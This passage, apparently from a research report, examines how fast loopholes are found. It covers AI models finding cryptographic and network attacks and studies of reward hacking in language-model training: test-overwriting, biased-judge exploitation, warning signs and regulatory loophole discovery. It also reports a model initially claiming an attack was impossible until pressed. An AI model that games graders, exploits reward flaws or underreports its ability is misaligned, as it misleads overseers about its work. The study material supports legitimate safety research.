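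They also found that each doubling of the number of machines added about as many new flaws as the previous doubling, so each further flaw might take twice as many machines as the one before. In their hypothetical example, Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month with 2.5 million. After Google fixes those five, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month.

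The cause is again that some flaws are much harder to find than others. If p is the chance that a single attempt finds a given flaw, the expected number of flaws found in n attempts is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all the flaws. When the values of p are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, this sum grows with the logarithm of n. Böhme and Falk point out that this rule fails if all the flaws are equally hard to find or if only one is left.

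Adding copies of the same searcher greatly shortens the wait for loopholes it was already likely to find, but only slowly expands the range of loopholes it finds. Suppose every tenfold increase in attempts uncovers two more loopholes, and an operator makes a million attempts before launch and fixes every loophole they reveal. Participants who make a million attempts a day should find about two more loopholes in the first 9 days and another two in the next 90. Without the operator's testing, they would also have found all the earlier loopholes on the first day.

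Copies also waste effort if they don't share results. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that used their earlier results to choose new inputs. When the fuzzers didn't share those results, the group did little better than 32 fuzzers that chose inputs without using earlier results. Practitioners who discussed the findings with Böhme and Falk thought improving the fuzzer would help more than buying machines, and one said better methods could cut the cost of each discovery by orders of magnitude.

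### When the searcher gets better

A more capable searcher has a higher chance of finding a given loophole. A hundred copies of a weak searcher can match one whose chance is a hundred times higher, but only if the weak searcher has some chance of finding the loophole at all. For example, people who only ever bet their lucky numbers would not have discovered that roll-down tickets in the Cash WinFall lottery were worth more than they cost, no matter how many of them played.

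An attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages, shows how much a new kind of searcher can change the time it takes to find a flaw. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard, and experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that halves the effective key strength, in about 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

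Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but they had not established whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. The model found one, with several copies working together. The first copy to consider the key idea rejected it, but another later made it work. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped organise the work.

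Comparing two years with 60 hours exaggerates the difference in speed. Nobody recorded how many hours the reviewers spent, several copies of the model worked in parallel, and the model could read everything the experts had published. But the experts had the same papers and did not find the attack. HAWK was also not yet in use, so nobody could have profited from the flaw.

A searcher's p can also be close to zero because it doesn't seriously try. When Anthropic asked the same model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, the model initially claimed that this was impossible. After a researcher told it several times to look for new ideas instead of easy ones, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, those runs would have looked like evidence that no better attack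 existed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests successive models on the same target. One target, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the detailed results.

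| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is probably above 78 percent, at a 95 percent confidence limit. By the same method, 12 failures in a row would put a model's rate below 22 percent, but not necessarily at zero. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten runs, so it is unclear whether the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not break in at all or only needed more tries. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions.

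The times in the table come from conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. One run can also include a great many failed ideas. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for *The Last Ones*, an earlier AISI network test with 32 steps.

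Some targets remain much harder than others, even for better models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges labelled easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, elite. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes in a new cryptography benchmark, but only six to twelve of the full-strength ones.

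A system that nobody changes can become easier to exploit as AI models improve. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need to do the security tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

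### Payoff and the cost of trying

Discovery also depends on whether people search at all. An attempt is worth making if pV is greater than c, where p is the chance that the attempt finds the loophole, V is the payoff from the loophole, and c is the cost of the attempt. If p is one in a million and an attempt costs one cent, the loophole has to pay more than $10,000. If the searcher were ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, or each attempt cost a tenth as much, that threshold would fall to $1,000.

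This threshold helps explain why some flaws last for years before people suddenly start looking for them. GPT-5's search of recent smart contracts only just passed it, finding flaws worth an average of $1.30 per contract at a cost of $1.22.

Someone who has found a flaw may wait for the prize to grow, so a larger payoff doesn't always mean earlier use. Johnson and colleagues model this choice as a game in which an attacker can use a flaw immediately or wait until the defender spends less on security, at the risk that somebody repairs the flaw in the meantime. If repairs happen at a constant rate λ, the chance that the flaw still works after a wait of τ is e^(−λτ). With a repair rate of 5 percent a month, a flaw has a 74 percent chance of lasting six months, so waiting that long is worthwhile only if the attack will then be worth at least 35 percent more. Security professionals suspected that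 attackers were saving up flaws before Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014, a date it had announced almost three years earlier.

Trying a loophole can also require risking money, as with the second loophole in Cash WinFall, or working to get access, as Michael Larson did to get on *Press Your Luck*.

### Visible rules and quick feedback

Participants who know the rules can do much of their searching for loopholes before launch, as EVE Online's players did with the loyalty-point formula. The effect of visibility is less clear for software. Open-source programs typically went slightly longer than closed ones before anyone reported a security flaw, but the two groups contained different programs, and public code also helps defenders find flaws.

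Feedback on each attempt may matter more than the published rules. A lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, anyone can open it in at most 40 tries. JPMorgan's traders got similar feedback from their daily report on bids. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reduces this feedback by hiding small changes in the score.

### The risk of punishment

The expected penalty for using a loophole is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. It probably discourages people from using loopholes more than from looking for them, since reading the rules closely is seldom an offence. A participant who expects a penalty may also wait longer before using a loophole, or use it less often to avoid attention.

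The electricity cases suggest that a threat of punishment can be too weak to stop a profitable search for loopholes. JPMorgan started most of its strategies after FERC's staff had begun investigating, and its settlement came to less than a third of the profit its traders had forecast. But this case doesn't show how many other companies the law deterred. Measuring that would require comparing similar markets with different penalties.

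### Ease of copying

Copying affects how fast a loophole spreads after someone first finds it. Rescorla describes a study by Browne and colleagues in which break-ins stayed relatively rare while attackers had only a description of a software flaw, then increased dramatically once a ready-made tool was available. A tool lets people exploit a flaw they could not have found or even understood, so the number of people exploiting it no longer depends on how many are skilled at finding flaws.

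Browne and colleagues also found that the total number of attacks using a flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. On that curve, half of the first year's attacks come in the first three months, and a quarter come in the first 23 days. An operator who takes a month to repair a publicly known loophole will therefore be too late to prevent much of the damage.

Copying can also shorten the wait before someone first exploits a loophole in a new system that shares an old design. Gerald Selbee, for example, needed no new search to profit from the Massachusetts lottery. In the search model, anyone who knows the earlier case has a p close to one for such a loophole, so the wait depends mostly on how soon one of those people hears about the new system.

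## How soon do AI models in training exploit a flawed reward?

Training runs leave a much fuller record than lotteries or markets. The software logs every attempt and its score, and researchers can restart a run from the same point many times to see how much the timing varies. They can also plant a loophole, so they know when it became available. But the models in these experiments are mostly small, and researchers who plant a loophole usually want the model to find it.

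Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 training runs of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. They counted exploitation as having started once it appeared in half of all rollouts. In 305 runs, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but it never saw that function. It could write its own run_tests() that accepted anything, and the grader gave full marks if that version passed. In the other 20 runs, the grader checked only the examples printed in the problem, so a program that returned those answers earned full marks.

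Runs of the larger model averaged about 190 steps and 12 hours. At that pace, exploitation that began at step 95 would start about six hours into the run.

### Why the starting rate does not settle the onset

Deng and colleagues found that they couldn't predict the onset of reward hacking just from how often a model hacked before training. A model that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. Onset also depended on the training recipe, meaning the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the number of rollouts. It varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe. When the researchers used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same recipe, they were off by 23.5 percent on average.

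The onset of hacking came earlier with more rollouts per problem. A standard step had 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems, or 256 in total. If one rollout in a thousand hacks, the first hack should appear after about four steps, or after about one step with 64 rollouts per problem. At that rate, the model finds the hack quickly in both cases, and most of the time before onset passes while the hack spreads.

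Starting with the easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. The likely reason is how the training algorithm compares rollouts. It measures each one against the others on the same problem, using

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The higher a rollout's advantage, the more strongly training reinforces its behaviour. Suppose one of 16 rollouts hacks and earns full reward. If all 15 honest attempts fail, the hack's advantage is about 3.9. If 12 of them succeed, it is about 0.5, because most of the group earned the same reward. Training therefore reinforces the hack about eight times more strongly on a problem the model can't yet solve than on one it usually solves. Training on easy problems first leaves many of the unsolved ones for the end.

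### Predicting the onset with a simulator

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts when hacking will begin without the full training run. It tracks only how likely the model is to solve each problem, hack it or do something else, and leaves out the model's internal settings.

1. Researchers sample the untrained model many times on each problem to estimate the three starting probabilities.
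2. The simulator picks the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws imaginary rollouts from their probabilities.
3. It gives each rollout an advantage, as the real algorithm would.
4. It adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the current batch, because learning to hack one problem can make the model more likely to hack others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run and records the onset. A hundred such simulations give a range of likely onsets.

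The simulator learns the size of the adjustments from a few real runs. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b). Here Δ is how far training has shifted a behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "something else"), and η is the learning rate. The latest batch of rollouts determines A, which makes earlier shifts grow or shrink, and b, which adds a new shift.

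The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's onset under eight recipes. Its predicted medians were off by 11.3 percent on average, about half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent.

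The researchers then used the simulator to choose four promising problem orders and tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orders, including the easy-first one, so the useful length of a run roughly doubled. The model also solved slightly more problems legitimately before onset, but the loophole remained. The simulator can predict only the spread of a hack that researchers already know how to detect, and it needs real runs on the same set of problems, so it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has seen.

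### Rare tricks and competing rewards

Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training AI models, ran much cheaper experiments, one of which took 30 minutes and cost $0.64. In its *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a model with one billion parameters wrote short texts and received a bonus for using a certain word, but was not told about the bonus. The total reward was (1 − w) × visible score + w × bonus, where w was the bonus's weight.

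In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

The "Tuesday" run is censored because it stopped at step 100, when the word was in 47.7 percent of stories and still rising. With 128 stories per step, a word that appears in 0.16 percent of stories should turn up about once every five steps, which gives training something to reinforce. The lowest frequencies are rough estimates, since they correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories.

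Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any behaviour the model sometimes produces, however rare. That is true in principle, but at this batch size a one-in-a-billion hack would take nearly eight million steps to appear once. Many real exploits require several unusual actions in a row, so they may start out far rarer than the word "Tuesday".

In other runs, the model had to follow writing rules, such as using no commas, while the hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver". When the visible score required every rule, which the model almost never managed, the word reached half of the texts by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, which the model always followed, this took 47 steps. When the score averaged seven rules and the model could keep improving, it took 77. The bonus had the most influence when the model had nothing else to gain, because the task was either too hard or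 already mastered.

A ban on the letter "v" increased the hacking, even though it should have discouraged "silver". The ban made a high visible score harder to reach, so the bonus became the easier way to raise the total.

Telling the model not to write about metals also seemed to backfire. Onset came at step 41 with that instruction and step 64 without it. The difference was smaller in a three-billion-parameter model, where onset came at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. These appear to be single runs, and Deng and colleagues' repeated runs varied so much that the difference in the larger model could easily be due to chance.

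### Exploiting a biased judge

Tests can't grade an essay or medical advice, so developers often use a second language model to score each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. This judge may be biased, for example toward answers that contain self-praise, and the model in training can learn to exploit those biases.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, an environment built to measure how quickly a model in training exploits a flawed reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. This let the researchers see whether the model was writing better answers or just collecting the bonus. They tested four such biases on VerInstruct, which covers instruction following, and HealthBench, which covers medical questions.

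The researchers defined onset as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The share had to reach only 15 to 30 percent, so these onsets are not directly comparable with those based on half of all rollouts.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
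|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | a fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | friendly closing phrases | – | none | – |
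| HealthBench | a fixed structure | – | none | – |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Suppose 10 of 100 good answers and 18 of 100 poor ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are then 10 to 90 (0.11) for good answers and 18 to 82 (0.22) for poor ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.5, so self-praise is more typical of poor answers. A ratio above 1 would mean it was more typical of good ones.

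The model exploited biases sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces the feature along with those answers. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so training on the normal judge's scores discouraged it.

The evidence for this pattern comes from only six runs. Small differences between ratios mean little, since three runs that rewarded the same words on HealthBench with different bonuses gave ratios of 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87. But the gap between self-praise and the other features is much larger than the spread among those three runs, and the order of onsets fits the pattern within each set of tasks.

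A larger bonus also brought earlier onset, by an amount that depended on the feature. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved onset from step 133 to step 70 for certain words on HealthBench, but only from step 316 to step 262 for the fixed structure on VerInstruct. The structure also spread slowly once the model had found it. Even when asked for it directly, the model produced it correctly only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

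In two of the eight settings, the model never exploited the bias. The researchers think the rewarded features were too rare in those tasks for the model to find them in the time available. In the other six, exploitation began after a median of about 209 steps. Including the two unexploited settings as censored cases raises the median to about 380 steps, provided both ran for at least 460.

### Models that barely learned to hack

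EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable grader. The group mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training to get them to exploit the graders. The models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

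Deng and colleagues saw much faster hacking in smaller models from the same family, so size alone can't explain the difference. Their models needed only one trick for every problem in a run, while EleutherAI's models faced many types of exploit, some of them difficult. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. In a separate experiment that supports this, EleutherAI trained four models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 percent and Qwen3 less than 5 percent.

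EleutherAI then decided to focus on GPT-OSS because it needed a model that would hack. This is a sensible way to study hacking, but it means published figures for when hacking starts come disproportionately from models and tasks that produce it quickly.

### Signs that appear before onset

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether a model starts to understand a flawed grader before it exploits it. Such an early sign would help an operator who plans to stop training when hacking begins. They trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model with a grader that had three known weaknesses. One was that the model could return an object programmed to compare as equal to whatever answer the test expected.

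At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score was the share of solutions for which the model's replies scored at least 4 on all three questions.

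The warning score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as at least 25 percent of rollouts in two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. This lead of about 40 steps depends partly on the choice of 0.35, which the researchers call descriptive. But the score also helped distinguish between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that looked equally safe. Among those with less than 5 percent hacking, the rate 20 steps later averaged 37 percent for checkpoints with a high score and 5 percent for those with a low score.

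About a third of the exploit mechanisms the model could explain when questioned were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems, so someone who read only that reasoning would have underestimated how much the model understood.

This understanding remained after the researchers replaced the flawed grader with a sound one at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps, but the warning score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed grader 80 steps later, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

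In another test, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three weaknesses at step 180. The model switched to the remaining one, and within 60 steps it was exploiting it in 49 to 61 percent of rollouts, depending on which weakness was left. The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit increased, so a model that has already learned to hack gives less warning before it turns to another exploit.

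The questions used solutions built around weaknesses the researchers already knew about. An operator could fix a known weakness before training, so a warning would be most useful for an unknown one. The study doesn't show how well the method would work on unknown weaknesses.

Other signs come too late to serve as warnings. Prime Intellect found that variation in the hidden bonus between rollouts peaked within two steps of onset. This is expected because the variance of an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. In five of six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset, at a cost of about five cents per run. But the agent could search the whole log, including the period after hacking took over.

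### Rediscovering loopholes in real regulations

The rules of a lottery or a subsidy also offer a reward for something measurable. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on such rules would lead it to find their loopholes. Their collection, SocioHack, has 72 simulated sets of rules. Thirty-two come from real regulations and contracts, on subjects such as insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, but leave out the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented rules to fictional worlds.

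The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and a list of what earned or lost points. Its instructions were to score highly and did not mention loopholes. Each round worked as follows:

1. The model wrote six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out their effects from a fixed description of the simulated world and added up the points.
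3. A plan that broke a rule earned no reward. The others earned more if they scored well within the group, with an extra reward for beating the best score so far.
4. Training made the better plans more likely, and Gemini wrote a new rule to close each loophole that had worked.

Over ten rounds, the model made 60 attempts per set of rules. The researchers compared this training with three methods that used the same number of attempts without training the model. Plain sampling drew all 60 plans at once, repeated prompting showed the model the growing list of new rules, and evolutionary search combined and altered the best plans. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

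| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reward | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Plain sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |

One of the trained model's plans for airline tickets included hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. The plan advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. It matched nine of the ten amendments in that set.

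Training found 7.5 percentage points more of the real loopholes than sampling from the untrained model did. If every real set had ten amendments, as the airline set did, that is 196 out of 320 compared with 172. The untrained model could already find most of the loopholes found in training, probably in part because its pretraining data described them. Hidden-city ticketing and the tricks used to extend drug patents, for example, are widely discussed online.

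The fictional worlds were meant to rule out this kind of memory, and there training did 8.5 points worse than plain sampling. On the invented rules with realistic settings, training beat sampling but not evolutionary search. The best evidence that training taught a general skill is that a model trained only on the real rules beat models trained directly on the invented and fictional ones by more than 15 points. However, that result comes from the best of several checkpoints, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for a checkpoint chosen in advance.

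The trained model's first successful strategy covered 44.4 percent of the real amendments on average, compared with 33.8 percent for plain sampling. The trained model's lead was larger at this point than at the end. If the first success usually came in the early rounds, training had barely changed the model by then, so something else must explain part of the lead.

Gemini also decided whether a plan matched a historical amendment. Two people checked 100 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on only 83, and a third person settled the rest. The final human judgments matched Gemini's in 93 cases. In three of the seven errors, Gemini counted a plan as exploiting a loophole when the plan only did what the amendment required. A broad plan can also match many amendments, as the airline plan did, without explaining how to exploit each of them in practice.

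Liu and colleagues also report that the model tended to find loopholes in the order lawmakers had closed them, but their evidence comes from a single set of rules, on drug patents. The model's first strategies matched a 2003 reform, the next matched a 2013 court ruling, and later ones matched proposals that Congress had not passed. With only two dated events, the order would match half the time by chance, and the model had probably read about both.

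Larger penalties delayed the model's first successful loophole but left the share of loopholes found by the end about the same. The researchers multiplied the points lost for outcomes such as a suspended account by factors from zero to 20. These penalties didn't discourage plans that avoided getting caught, and the model could keep looking until it found one.

The researchers also extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real sets, adding new rules throughout. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each set, 219 in total, and kept finding more until the end. Later plans often reworded the same trick to comply with the latest rule, so some of the 219 are probably variations on one idea. Many of Gemini's new rules banned the visible form of a plan without removing what made it profitable.

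The extra rules made the remaining loopholes less rewarding and harder to use. Scores in four of the five sets peaked early and then declined, and in four sets none of the model's plans passed the checks in the final round. But this took dozens of new rules in most of the sets, and a real regulator could seldom add one after every six attempts.

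## Does pausing to patch the loophole work?

SocioHack could add a rule after every six attempts because nobody lost money while the model searched for loopholes. The operator of a live system often has to stop it, repair the loophole and start it again. This approach, called pause-and-patch, is attractive because the operator doesn't have to predict which loophole participants will find next. How well it works depends on how often participants find loopholes, how soon the operator notices, and whether the repairs hold.

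### The arithmetic of stopping and repairing

Suppose participants exploit a new loophole T days after each restart, and a repair takes R days. The system then runs for T/(T + R) of the time. With five-day repairs, it runs 86 percent of the time if each exploit comes 30 days after a restart, and 17 percent if it comes after one day.

| Time to next exploit | 5-day repairs | 1-day repairs | 5-day repairs, exploit unnoticed for 10 days |
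|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | 97% | 67% |
| 5 days | 50% | 83% | 25% |
| 1 day | 17% | 50% | 6% |

The first two columns of percentages assume that the operator stops the system as soon as an exploit begins. The last column assumes that the operator takes ten days to notice, and only the days before the exploit count as normal running. If a loophole loses $10,000 a day, that delay costs $100,000 per loophole before the repair starts.

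Participants who find loopholes faster shorten T but don't speed up repairs. If they become 30 times faster, a system that ran 86 percent of the time will run 17 percent of the time, unless repairs become faster too.

Patches can also open new loopholes. Suppose a system starts with K loopholes and each patch opens a new one with probability q. The first K repairs open qK new loopholes on average, repairing those opens q²K more, and so on. The average total number of repairs is K(1 + q + q² + …) = K/(1 − q). With 20 loopholes and q = 0.2, the operator needs an average of 25 repairs, or 125 days of downtime at five days each. The average rises to 40 repairs at q = 0.5 and 200 at q = 0.9. At q = 1, every repair opens another loophole, so the repairs never end.

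The figure of 17 percent is too low for many systems, because participants usually find the easy loopholes first. For example, suppose a million attempts a day would uncover a system's three loopholes after about 14 minutes, one day and 100 days of running time. If the system pauses for five days to repair each loophole, it runs for only about one of its first 11 days. It then runs for about 99 days without a break, so it has run for 91 percent of the time when somebody finds the hardest loophole.

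An operator can therefore judge a series of patches by whether the time between exploits is getting longer. If it isn't, the system may have many equally easy loopholes, the patches may be opening new ones, or the participants may be improving.

### New World: a pause that opened a loophole

In *New World*, an online game that Amazon launched in 2021, the pause created a new loophole. After players found a way to duplicate coins and items while trading, Amazon disabled all transfers of wealth between players on 1 November that year, according to Dexerto's *New World ban waves hit*. The freeze covered direct trades, the auction house and the shared treasuries that groups of players used to pay for towns. Several hours later, Amazon's staff learned of a second way to duplicate coins, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New World Just Had A Dire 24 Hours*.

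Mein-MMO's *New World reacts harshly to gold exploit* explains how the exploit worked. The leader of a company could order a town project and charge it to the company's treasury. Because Amazon had frozen the treasuries, the payment failed and the game deducted nothing. But the server registered a failed project and refunded its cost anyway, so a 10,000-coin project added 10,000 coins to the treasury. Players were triggering this by accident, as PC Gamer reported in *Players are accidentally triggering New World's latest gold duplication exploit*. Amazon confirmed in a forum post, quoted in Palumbo's *New World Trading Temporarily Disabled due to New Exploit*, that the exploit "only occurs with the economy control in place".

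The freeze did limit the damage from its own bug, since players couldn't take the new coins out of a frozen treasury. Amazon fixed the problem in its next update and turned trading back on. But the freeze had hurt honest players. Amazon's statement, reproduced in Icy Veins' *Developer Blog on Most Current New World Issues*, also promised to compensate companies that had fallen behind on taxes or town upkeep because of it.

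SlashGear doubted that freezing the economy was better than taking the whole game offline for maintenance. With the game offline, nobody could have ordered a town project. A partial pause keeps more of the system running, but in a state that its designers may never have tested.

Later that month, players found a way to duplicate trophies, and Amazon disabled trading again, according to TechRaptor's *New World trading disabled*. It is unclear whether an earlier fix created this loophole or it had existed from the start. Amazon eventually banned more than 1,000 players and removed 98 percent of the duplicated items and coins still in the game, according to TechRaptor's *New World bans hit over 1000 exploiters*. A game studio can do this because it controls every account, but a lottery or a power market can rarely take back what it has paid out.

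### Compound: nine days to a repair

The lending service Compound noticed its loophole within hours but had no quick way to close it. Compound rewards users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the service's code. One such change, Proposal 62, took effect on 29 September 2021. It altered how the service distributed rewards and fixed an earlier bug, but also let some users claim far more COMP than intended. The company that built the service acknowledged the unusual payments that evening, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021).

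Within hours, a community member submitted Proposal 63, a stop-gap that would switch off the rewards. But every change had to go through a review period, a vote and a final waiting period called a timelock, which together took seven days, according to Tally, a newsletter on blockchain governance. The wait gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike a change or if someone malicious has gained control.

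OpenZeppelin (2019) had pointed out in an audit of the timelock that honest administrators would be unable to lock the service down if somebody found a critical bug. Compound's developers had added a role called the pause guardian to deal with this, but in 2021 stopping the rewards still took a vote.

The faulty contract initially held about 280,000 COMP, but transfers from a reserve during the wait raised the amount at risk to about 480,000. Proposal 63 won its vote, but its proposer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collected COMP automatically. Proposal 64, a repair that avoided this problem, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug went live.

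By mid-October, about 163,000 of the wrongly claimed tokens had been returned, 130,000 tokens remained unclaimed and roughly 200,000 were still missing, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). A few days earlier, Tally had valued the missing tokens at around $60 million. Many people who received extra COMP had collected what the contract made available to them without looking for a loophole.

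The stop-gap took hours to write and would have taken a week to apply, so Compound's process for changing its rules caused almost all of the delay. Some services, such as Compound's competitor Aave, let a small group make emergency changes without the usual process. This speeds up repairs, but users have to trust that group not to misuse its power.

### Verge: the same trick after a patch

Verge, a digital currency designed for privacy, suffered two attacks by almost the same method in 2018. Its miners produced blocks using five algorithms and supplied each block's timestamp. The software made mining easier when blocks seemed to be arriving slowly. According to a user called ocminer, quoted in Sophos' *Hacker mines up to 1 million in Verge after exploiting major bug* (2018), an attacker dated a block an hour in the past, so the network treated that algorithm's last block as an hour old and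 immediately accepted the attacker's next one. Repeating this also lowered the mining difficulty.

The developers had to withdraw their first fix because it stopped new wallets from synchronising with the network, according to a user quoted in Finance Magnates' *51 Percent Attacks Appear to Have Hit Verge and Electroneum*. A later patch stopped the attack. But on 22 May, about six weeks after the first reports, The Next Web's *Hackers exploit Verge blockchain vulnerabilities to steal over $1.7M* (2018) reported a second theft, of about 35 million coins in a few hours.

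Coin Bureau's *Verge (XVG) Suffers a Severe Miner Network Attack* reports that the attackers still used false times but spread their blocks over two algorithms instead of one. In Bitcoin Magazine's *Verge cryptocurrency suffers its second hack*, ocminer, who had spotted both attacks, calls the April fix "only a band-aid". The patch seems to have blocked one way of using false times but left another open.

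CoinDesk's *Verge's Blockchain Attacks Are Worth a Sober Second Look* traces the weakness to two design choices. Verge accepted transactions over a two-hour window, which left room for false timestamps, and it adjusted its mining difficulty every two hours (Bitcoin does so every two weeks). Each choice had a purpose, so removing them would have meant giving up part of what the developers wanted from the currency.

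### How often software patches fail

Software makers repair flaws far more often than people who run games or currencies do, so their records give a better idea of how often repairs fail. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), by Google's Project Zero research team, reports that a quarter of the zero-days detected in use by attackers in 2020 were closely related to previously disclosed flaws. The review attributes this to incomplete patches, which don't fully fix the root cause of a flaw.

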